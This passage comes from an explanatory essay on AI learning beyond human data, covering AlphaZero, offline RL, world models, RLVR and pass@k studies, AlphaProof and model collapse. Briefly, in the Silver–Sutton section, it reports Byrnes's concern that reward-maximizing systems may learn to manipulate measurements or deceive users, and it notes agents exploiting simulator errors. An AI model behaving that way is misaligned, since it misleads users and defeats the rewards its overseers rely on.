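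AlphaGo Zero still depended on human knowledge, though of a different kind. Its developers gave it the rules, a scoring method and a network suited to grids. Because rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, they also turned each position into eight training examples. Rotating photographs, which Dale and colleagues discuss, is the same kind of human contribution.

### Counting the games

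DeepMind then extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with AlphaZero. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the leading shogi program, and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

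*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours of training. The 2018 paper gives 140 million games in 13 days. Yamashita (2019) noticed the change in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018* and asked other Go programmers whether it was a misprint. A longer training run is the more likely explanation, because the 13-day figure also appears in the main text of the 2018 paper and in an announcement by DeepMind (2018).

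| Program | Human games | Games of self-play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 paper | about 160,000 | more than 30 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | none | 4.9 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | none | 29 million |
| AlphaZero, chess | none | 44 million |
| AlphaZero, shogi | none | 24 million |
| AlphaZero, Go, 2017 figure | none | 21 million |
| AlphaZero, Go, 2018 figure | none | 140 million |

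AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours, roughly 240 times as many as a person would play in fifty years at ten games a day. What it learned from them applied only to chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same design learned chess, shogi and Go, but a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

The amount of human data therefore fell to zero, but whether the total grew depends on whether we count games or positions. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used fewer self-play games than AlphaGo had. But AlphaGo's winner-predicting network learned from only one position per game, while AlphaGo Zero learned from every position. At 150 moves per game, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games contain over 700 million positions, each with its own search result. That is more than ten times as many positions as AlphaGo's two main training sets combined, which held 30 million each.

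Producing these games took most of the computing power. During AlphaZero's training, 5,000 chips generated games and 16 chips of a newer type trained the network on them. The computation needed depends on the training method as well as the game. In his interview with Dwarkesh, the robotics researcher Eric Jang says that KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40. He adds that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars.

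Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, thinks it is fair to count games that a program plays against itself as data, even though nobody had to collect them. One objection is that a person also thinks through many positions without moving a piece. Byrnes says he would find it interesting if someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the other 39,999,900 "in its head", but he would still consider the total of 40 million important to understanding how AlphaZero works.

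Byrnes's reason is that a person who replays a memory or plays chess mentally isn't paying much attention to anything else, so the mental practice replaces other experience. AlphaZero's practice didn't displace other experience, and there was vastly more of it. Byrnes accepts that generated experience is useful to an engineer who has plenty of computing power and little data, but that usefulness doesn't show that the program learns as efficiently as a person.

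We can reasonably measure AlphaZero's data use by counting only human games or by counting all the games it trained on. It needed no human games, so running out of them was not a problem, but it learned very little from each game it played against itself.

### Better results from a fixed record

AlphaGo Zero could always get more data by playing another game. A hospital that wants to improve its treatments using old patient records cannot go back and try other treatments on those patients, and a factory may not want an untrained robot to experiment on its machines. Offline reinforcement learning handles such cases by learning from a fixed record of actions and their results. It can find a better course of action than any in the record by combining the good parts of attempts that were poor overall, which researchers call stitching.

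Imagine someone has recorded two walks through a small maze. The first goes from room A through B and C to a dead end, D. The second starts in room F, goes in circles for a while, then passes through C and E to the exit. Neither walk goes from A to the exit.

A model that copies what the walkers did in each room will go from A to B and then to C. In C, it has seen one person turn towards D and one towards E, so it finds the exit half the time. Taking a majority vote doesn't help, because the vote is tied. If ten people had made the first walk, voting would send the model to the dead end every time.

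Stitching assigns a value to each move according to where it can lead:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the room the move leads to, and the maximum is over the recorded moves a′ from that room. The factor γ, say 0.9, makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones. If reaching the exit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the move from E to the exit is worth 1, the move from C to E is worth 0.9, and the move from C to D is worth 0.

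Only the unsuccessful walker moved from B to C, but the value of that move depends on the best known move from C, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The move from A to B is worth 0.729. Someone who always takes the most valuable move will walk from A through B, C and E to the exit, and a hundred more walks to the dead end would not change this.

Every step of the new route was already in the record, so the method stays within the limits of the data processing inequality. For the same reason, no calculation could have stitched the two walks together if they had not crossed at C, and none can reveal a shortcut that nobody took.

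In larger problems, a neural network must estimate the values because most situations occur only once. It may overestimate an action that is not in the record. The maximum in the formula selects these overestimates and passes them back to earlier moves. A program that can act would try the action and correct the estimate, but one that learns from a fixed record cannot. Offline methods therefore usually penalize actions that differ too much from the recorded ones, which also limits how far they can improve on the record.

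### Practice inside a learned simulator

A program can get more from its experience if it learns to predict what each action will do, because it can then practise on those predictions. AlphaZero searched through future positions by applying the rules of the game. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned a model of its environment and used that to search instead, so it didn't need the rules.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, is a descendant of MuZero. It compresses each observation into an internal description and predicts how that description and the reward would change after each action. It then searches through these predictions to select an action. It also searches from old experiences again with its improved model, so one moment of play can provide new training targets many times.

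The researchers tested it on Atari video games with a limit of 100,000 decisions per game, which is about two hours of play. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference score, its median score was 1.29 and its average was 2.43, raised by a few very high scores. The LessWrong essay that Byrnes was commenting on reports that the program still did badly on some games in which rewards are rare and a player must explore for a long time to find one. People start such games with helpful expectations, such as that a key will open a door, while the program had to discover everything by chance.

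EfficientZero V2 had only two hours of real experience, but it did much more searching and retraining for each minute of play than a simpler learner would, so Byrnes's objection applies here too. Its results show that computation can replace a good deal of interaction with the world, though not that the total practice, real and imagined, was small.

Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), learned without playing at all. Its goal was to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools. This takes thousands of actions in the right order, since a player first needs wood, then stone, then iron tools. The previous version, DreamerV3, had learned to collect diamonds without human demonstrations, but only by playing the game.

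The Dreamer 4 researchers used 2,500 hours of recordings of hired players, including their mouse and keyboard actions, to train a large model to predict how the video would continue after any action. Notes of events in the recordings supplied the rewards. The agent then practised inside the predicted video, improving by reinforcement learning, and didn't play the real game until the test. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recorded data, though it did so in only a small share of its attempts. It also did substantially better than earlier imitation-based systems that used 100 times as much data.

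When the researchers supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings, the model retained most of its ability to predict what an action would do. This could make the method easier to use elsewhere, because videos without recorded actions are far more common than videos with them.

Dreamer 4 beat other programs that learned from recordings, but this isn't evidence that it played better than the people who were recorded. A learned simulator also has errors, which an agent practicing in it can exploit. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an action produces a diamond, the agent will learn to repeat that action. The recordings limit where the simulator can be trusted, just as they limit which routes stitching can find.

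### Where the method works

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero relied on conditions that few other problems meet. The program could simulate a move exactly with almost no computation, and the rules determined the result of each game unambiguously. Self-play also supplied an opponent of suitable strength at every stage of training. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see the whole board.

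Outside games, the time each trial takes is a serious restriction. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been an hour-long laboratory experiment, running them all on one set of equipment would have taken about 560 years. Even some video games take much more play to learn than Go. According to the LessWrong essay, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated roughly 18 years' worth of human play and then needed 13,300 years of self-play to reach the highest league.

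A program trained on millions of games can still have large gaps in its play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to defeat KataGo. Their best attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that make it stronger than any person. The attack won by luring KataGo into forming a circular group of stones and then slowly surrounding it, not by playing better Go. KataGo didn't recognize that the group was in danger until it was too late to save it.

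The attack needed less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it also worked against other leading Go programs. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the attack and used it to beat programs that would normally beat a professional easily.

Self-play teaches a program about positions that arise between players like itself. Good players rarely build such circles, so KataGo got little practice judging them, however many games it played. Some of the same researchers later tested several defences, including training KataGo against the attack. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained opponents found others. These programs play better than people on average and against normal opponents, but not in every position.

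### The proposal to learn from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want to extend this approach far beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitation is reaching its limits because developers have used or will soon use up most of the best human data, and because that data lacks the most important discoveries, which no person has made yet. They expect experience to become the main source of improvement because systems produce more of it as they act and better experience as they improve.

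The systems they propose would learn for longer and more directly than today's chatbots. A health assistant, for example, might follow someone's sleep and activity over many months and learn which advice works for that person. Its rewards would come from measurable effects, such as resting heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of each answer. Users would still influence which measurements count. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build such systems.

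The argument about a ceiling is sound for any system that only imitates, and AlphaGo Zero clearly got past that ceiling. The case is weaker on the supply of experience. A Go program gets the result of a game in minutes, but the health assistant has to wait months to find out whether its advice worked, and many other things will have changed by then. A learned simulator could shorten the wait if it were accurate enough, but the LessWrong essay points out that nobody has yet demonstrated one that covers anything like the range of subjects language models deal with.

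Rewards are another difficulty. A win in Go is exactly what the designers want, but a low resting heart rate is only a sign of good health, and a drug could produce it in someone who is ill. In a 2025 reply, Byrnes argues that the essay leaves the central safety problem unsolved. A system that learns to maximize a measurement or a user's approval may learn to manipulate the measurement or deceive the user, and it will get better at this with experience. Silver and Sutton address part of this concern by letting user feedback adjust the reward over time. This works as long as users notice problems and the system has not learned to influence their feedback.

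Human data may also remain useful as a starting point. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because every game of Go ends with a winner, so even terrible play produces something to learn from. Random typing almost never produces a working program or a valid proof, and a system that never succeeds gets no reward. A model that has learned to imitate people succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

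The method extends most easily to areas that resemble games. One commenter on the essay points out that when a language model learns to program, running its code often takes less compute and is more accurate than predicting what the code would do. The computer is then an exact simulator, and a test suite can provide the score.

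## Does reinforcement learning give language models abilities their training text did not?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at a task, which a verifier scores. Most tasks are programming exercises with tests or mathematics problems with known answers. OpenAI's o1 was among the first models to learn this way on a large scale, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first openly available model to match it.

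RLVR begins with a base model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. When RLVR raises the model's scores, the model may have gained new abilities, or it may only be using old ones more often. Researchers still disagree about which happens.

### How a group of attempts changes the model

A widely used algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers, each with its own reasoning. The verifier gives answer i a reward rᵢ, which is 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group by calculating an advantage:

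Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean is the group's average reward, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in answers with a negative advantage. The cycle then repeats with more problems.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so training reinforces a rare right answer more strongly than a common one.

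The verifier checks only the final result, so GRPO treats all the tokens in an answer alike. If a correct answer includes unnecessary steps, those steps become more probable too.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The rewards then give training no reason to change anything, however hard or important the problem was. The same happens when all 16 answers are right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group contains at least one success and at least one failure:

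1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. At p = 1/2, almost every group of 16 contains both. At p = 1/1000, only 1.6% of groups do, so about 62 groups in every 63 teach the model nothing.

RLVR reinforces answers that the model already gives occasionally, which is the main theoretical reason to doubt that it can produce new abilities. The argument isn't conclusive, because practice on easier problems may help with harder ones. If that practice raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a group of 16 attempts will contain at least one success about 15% of the time, and the problem will start to contribute to training.

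### Testing for new ability with many attempts

Researchers usually test whether an ability is new by giving the base model many attempts at the same problems. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has about a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts.

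Drawing exactly k answers would give a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the c right ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If two of ten answers are right, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Comparing pass@k at a large k, where k is the number of attempts per problem, separates new ability from better use of old ability. For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 80% of the time and the second never. Its pass@1 would rise from 5% to 40%, but over 256 attempts the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first.

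The test can miss problems that a model solves only rarely. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 256 independent attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. With an enormous number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution to any problem that has one, so there is no absolute limit on which solvable problems a model can solve.

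Pass@k also gives a model credit for one right answer among 255 wrong ones, which is of little use to someone who can't tell which one is right. Greater reliability can amount to a new ability when a task has many steps. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and a single error ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time can do every step, but it finishes only about once in a million attempts, so in practice it can't do the task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of the time.

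### Base models catch up

In the best-known study of this kind, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models they tested on mathematics came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both versions of each model answered the same prompts, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

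The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

The individual problems show the same pattern. Of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, a seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Of about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved one that the earlier model had missed, but missed four that the earlier model had solved.

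Yue and colleagues also followed one model during GRPO training. The table gives its scores on 2,000 practice problems and on 821 new problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
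| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 nearly tripled on the new problems, while pass@256 fell by about five points. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the practice problems but only three on the new ones.

The evidence that RLVR does not widen the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that it narrows that range. In tests of six versions of the algorithm, the trained models' pass@256 scores on new problems all stayed within about two points of the base model's, and a few were slightly higher. On the same problems, every trained model's score with one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256.

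Lucky guessing does not seem to be the main explanation for the base models' success, although the evidence comes from small samples. Guessing was a concern because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. A base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 hard school mathematics problems, and to five of the six AIME problems the researchers could judge clearly.

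Another possible cause is loss of variety, since a trained model's answers are more alike than a base model's. Raising the trained model's temperature to restore variety helped slightly but did not close the gap. By contrast, a small model trained by distillation, learning from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR mostly makes existing ones more likely.

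They think the cause is the size of the search. A Go player chooses among a few hundred moves at most, but the number of answers a language model could write grows exponentially with their length in tokens. Only the habits a model learned in pretraining keep it from writing nonsense, and those habits also determine which solutions it tries. An attempt far outside them will probably fail, and training will then make it even less likely.

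One of their arguments is weaker than the rest. For two AIME problems, they calculated the probability that the base model assigned to each token of the trained model's answers, and the average was high. But an average over thousands of tokens can easily be high even if the solution depends on a few improbable ones.

### A few decisions matter most

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such tokens using Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter base model, and a version they had trained with GRPO. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

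The researchers then had the two models write answers together. Both models predicted each token, and the base model wrote it unless they disagreed about which token was most probable, in which case the trained model chose it. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but the combination solved 18.4% of the problems in one attempt. This recovered about 90% of the gain from training, though with 120 problems the uncertainty range is 77% to 109%.

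Each borrowed token affects everything after it, so borrowing even a small share of tokens can change an answer substantially. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's.

If RLVR only sharpened the base model's output distribution, making likely answers more likely, a suitable sampling method should produce the same gain without training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested a method that samples answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. This resembles lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. The method recovered roughly a fifth to a quarter of the gain on an easier benchmark and gave no consistent improvement on AIME. The sampler had trouble with long answers, so a better one might recover more of the gain, but on this evidence "sharpening" is too simple a description of what RLVR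 does.

Some of the gain is possible without further training. The trained model starts its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with the same word raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the total gain. Results like this, along with reports that some models improve after training on one example or on random rewards, suggest that part of what RLVR does is switch a base model into a useful style of working.

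The rest is harder to imitate. The trained model writes "Wait" about six times per answer, often before checking its work, while the base model rarely writes it. In one successful answer, the trained model adds 404 and 405, then checks whether it has counted anything twice. But inserting "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule lowered its score to 4.5%. The trained model had learned when to check. Most of its other useful choices were ordinary changes of wording, with no pattern that a simple rule could capture.

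With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the base model could be. The combination also runs both models at every token, so it uses more compute for the same number of attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions the base model could never produce, but their result shows that a trained model can make better decisions than its base model without solving more problems when both get many attempts. A tie on that test therefore doesn't prove that the trained model learned nothing.

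### Making unsolved problems teachable

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues claim that prolonged reinforcement learning does extend a model's reasoning beyond its base model's. Cai and colleagues describe such training as longer and carefully controlled. The control probably matters as much as the length, since pass@256 fell steadily over the 450 steps Yue and colleagues followed.

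Cai and colleagues addressed the groups of failures. They first gave each student model 256 attempts at every practice problem to find which ones it rarely or never solved. In each round, a stronger teacher model then wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the limit of what the student could solve. The student learned to imitate these solutions, then continued with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times, making the problems harder or easier depending on the student's progress.

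Across five models, the students' average pass@256 on AIME and another mathematics benchmark was 9.8 points higher than the base models' average, while ordinary RLVR lowered the base models' average by half a point. Counting each model's failures separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The students solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that their base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

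These results don't show that reinforcement learning alone creates new abilities, because the teacher's solutions introduced new reasoning. The researchers don't report what the students could do after imitating the teacher but before GRPO, so the contribution of each step is unclear. They plausibly suggest that a few examples raise the chance of success from almost zero to a few percent, which gives GRPO successes to reinforce.

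The base models' scores in this study are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved no AIME problems from 2024 or 2025 on its first attempt, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured about 20% for the Qwen3-8B base model on the same two years. Differences in prompts, length limits or model version could explain the gap. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from students learning to give complete answers in the expected form. Ordinary RLVR also tripled Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 problems, from 12.2% to 36.7%, which doesn't fit the claim that it never widens the range of problems a model can solve.

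### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with the kind of search that AlphaZero used. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learned to write proofs in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics. For example, a tactic might split the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

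AlphaProof's three-billion-parameter network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. It could then suggest tactics and estimate how far a goal was from being proved. A tree search tried the suggested tactics and explored promising branches more, while Lean rejected invalid tactics at once.

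A system that learns mathematics needs many different problems, whereas Go has only one starting position. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. The translations did not have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof could practise trying to prove or disprove. AlphaProof lost one point for each tactic it used, which encouraged short proofs. The network then learned from successful attempts, which made the next round of searches stronger.

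For especially hard problems, AlphaProof continued learning during the test. It generated variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before returning to the original. This is another way to learn when every attempt at a problem fails, because the system may still solve some variants and learn methods that apply to the original.

The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation on Google's AI chips. The Putnam is a competition for university students in North America, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading competition for secondary-school students.

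| Average computation per problem | High-school competitions | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes of search | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours of search | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into Lean. Each of AlphaProof's solutions then took two to three days, far longer than contestants get. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, another language model suggested hundreds of candidates,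 and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

Hubert and colleagues also compared AlphaProof with earlier stages of itself, which is similar to a test at large k. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search per problem. Earlier versions did not reach that level even with far more search, at least within the budgets DeepMind tried. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that reinforcement learning can extend what a language model can solve.

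AlphaProof differs from ordinary RLVR in ways that could explain this. Its search can abandon a bad step and try another, while an ordinary language model has to write a whole answer before it gets a score. AlphaProof also trained on tens of millions of problems, using about 80,000 chip-days, while the experiment that Yue and colleagues followed used 2,000 problems. The limits seen in the experiments on small models may therefore come more from short training on a few thousand problems than from reinforcement learning itself.

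### Problems that nobody had solved

People had already solved every competition problem in these tests. Open problems are a stricter test because no text contains their solutions. Many of the 2026 results on open problems involved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which are listed on a public website.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first Erdős problem that the paper's author regards as solved autonomously by AI, with no earlier solution in the literature. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January 2026. Two days later, Aristotle completed a second proof after a further response from GPT-5.2 Pro. People still chose the problem and passed the work from one system to the other.

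Lean verifies that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. Lean can't determine whether the result is new, since a forgotten paper might contain the same proof.

DeepMind's Aletheia, which is based on Gemini, solved the main case of another Erdős problem, number 1051, with a proof in ordinary mathematical language. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that a different system later checked the results in the paper on this problem by writing a complete formal proof of them in 8,513 lines of Lean. That system received the exact statements to prove in a separate file, which made it harder to pass the check by proving something easier. It also formalized a second paper, bringing the total to seven theorems on four Erdős problems.

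Other systems have had similar successes. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), AxiomProver solved and formalized Fel's conjecture, an open question in algebra. *h1* (2026) compares a new prover with DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problem instances. The new prover found proofs of five that Lean accepted, but its attempts on the sixth reached Lean's time limits. These results are weaker evidence of discovery because DeepMind had already published its results, but they show that more than one system can find such proofs.

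OpenAI has made much larger claims. On 8 September 2026, it announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it released 722 manuscripts written by the same model, many with formal proofs in Lean. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), which studies AI-generated mathematics, cites the collection. OpenAI has not released the model. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

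Anyone can check the formal proofs by rerunning Lean, without trusting OpenAI. Specialists need to read the other manuscripts, so the count of 722 papers is not yet a count of established theorems.

The formally checked results are strong evidence that AI systems can go beyond what people have produced, at least where the answer follows from known axioms.

But they don't show how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-5.2 Pro or its newer model trained on, and outsiders can't test their base models on the same problems with the same number of attempts. A solution might depend on methods from the pretraining text, reinforcement learning, search during the test, or all of these. The experiments on small open models can separate these causes, but those models are far from solving research problems.

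### Tasks that can be checked and repeated cheaply

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a proof in Lean, and a system can attempt the same problem a million times without changing it. Even so, after training on variants of the problems, AlphaProof solved 76% of past IMO problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics, which is about counting and arranging things. Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is worth proving, and Hubert and colleagues note that research mathematics requires new concepts and a sense of which questions are interesting.

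Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a checkable result is not enough for reinforcement learning to work well. His example is computer use, in which a model operates websites and applications as a person would. Models have improved at this more slowly than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through or a form was submitted. Patel thinks one reason is that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from exactly the same starting point.

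A thousand copies of a model can each work on an identical copy of a piece of software, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, though building them currently takes a lot of labour.

GRPO scores an answer by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem, but nobody can run the same election campaign 16 times. Patel also mentions starting a business and winning a court case as other examples. The results of such projects may take months or years to arrive and be hard to trace to particular decisions, as with the health assistant that Silver and Sutton propose.

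Slow progress on computer use is only suggestive evidence for this argument, and Patel gives other possible reasons for it. Good training data is scarcer for images than for text, and video quickly fills the space for a model's input. He also expects rapid progress on computer use once models can program accurate copies of common applications. Such copies would remove the obstacle for websites but not for elections, for which no accurate simulator exists.

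AI companies are betting that they won't need one. If a model practises on enough different tasks that are easy to check and repeat, it may learn general skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, that also work on other tasks. Patel considers this an open question. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short inputs may get worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks may not fully transfer to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

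The small experiments give some support to both sides. In the training run that Yue and colleagues studied, 150 steps of reinforcement learning on one set of mathematics problems raised pass@1 on a different mathematics benchmark from 34.5% to 74.4%. Another 300 steps added less than two percentage points on that benchmark, while the score on the training problems kept rising. Both sets contained only mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, so even the larger gain is weak evidence that such training would help a model argue a court case or run a business.

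## Can a model learn from its own output without getting worse?

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof could learn from their own attempts because the rules of Go and the Lean proof checker separated good attempts from bad ones. If each new model trains on the previous one's unfiltered output, the models usually get worse, gradually losing quality and variety. Researchers call this model collapse.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

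Collapse happens even to a very simple model, such as a bell curve fitted to 100 people's heights. It happens if you draw 100 new heights from that curve, fit a second curve to those, and keep going, using only the latest 100 heights each time.

A common way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The estimated variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, x̄:

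σ̂² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is slightly too small on average. If generation t has variance σₜ², then

E[σₜ₊₁²] = (1 − 1/n) σₜ²

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a generation. After 100 generations, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, is left.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias, but the curve still collapses. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly one, and multiplying by many such factors usually shrinks a number. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. With n = 100, the variance in a typical run still falls by about 1% a generation, and the average over many runs stays level only because the variance grows a lot in a few of them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and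 colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance converges to zero with probability one, even with the corrected estimate.

When models train on the output of earlier models, rare events disappear first. A word that appears once per thousand words on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words. A model that copies the sample's frequencies gives a missing word zero probability, and later models trained on its output can't recover the word. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare events early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and usually has much less variety.

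They gave the first prominent demonstration in language models. They used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 34 means the model predicts about as well as if it were guessing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on a set of Wikipedia articles lowered the model's perplexity on similar articles from 115 to 34. They then had the model write a continuation for every 64-token block of the articles, trained the next model on these continuations, and repeated the process.

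Later models trained without any original data did worse than the first, though still much better than the model did before any training on the articles. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more about churches, but by the fifth generation the text was about something translated into more than 100 languages.

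The sampling method probably contributed to the decline. The researchers used beam search, which compares several continuations and returns the most probable, so it drops unusual wording much as a low temperature does. In the chess models, a low temperature mostly removed blunders. Over many generations, the same process also discards uncommon but correct outputs.

### Keeping the original data

In practice, old text stays on the internet when models add new text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacing the old data with model output at each generation and adding the output to the old data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size.

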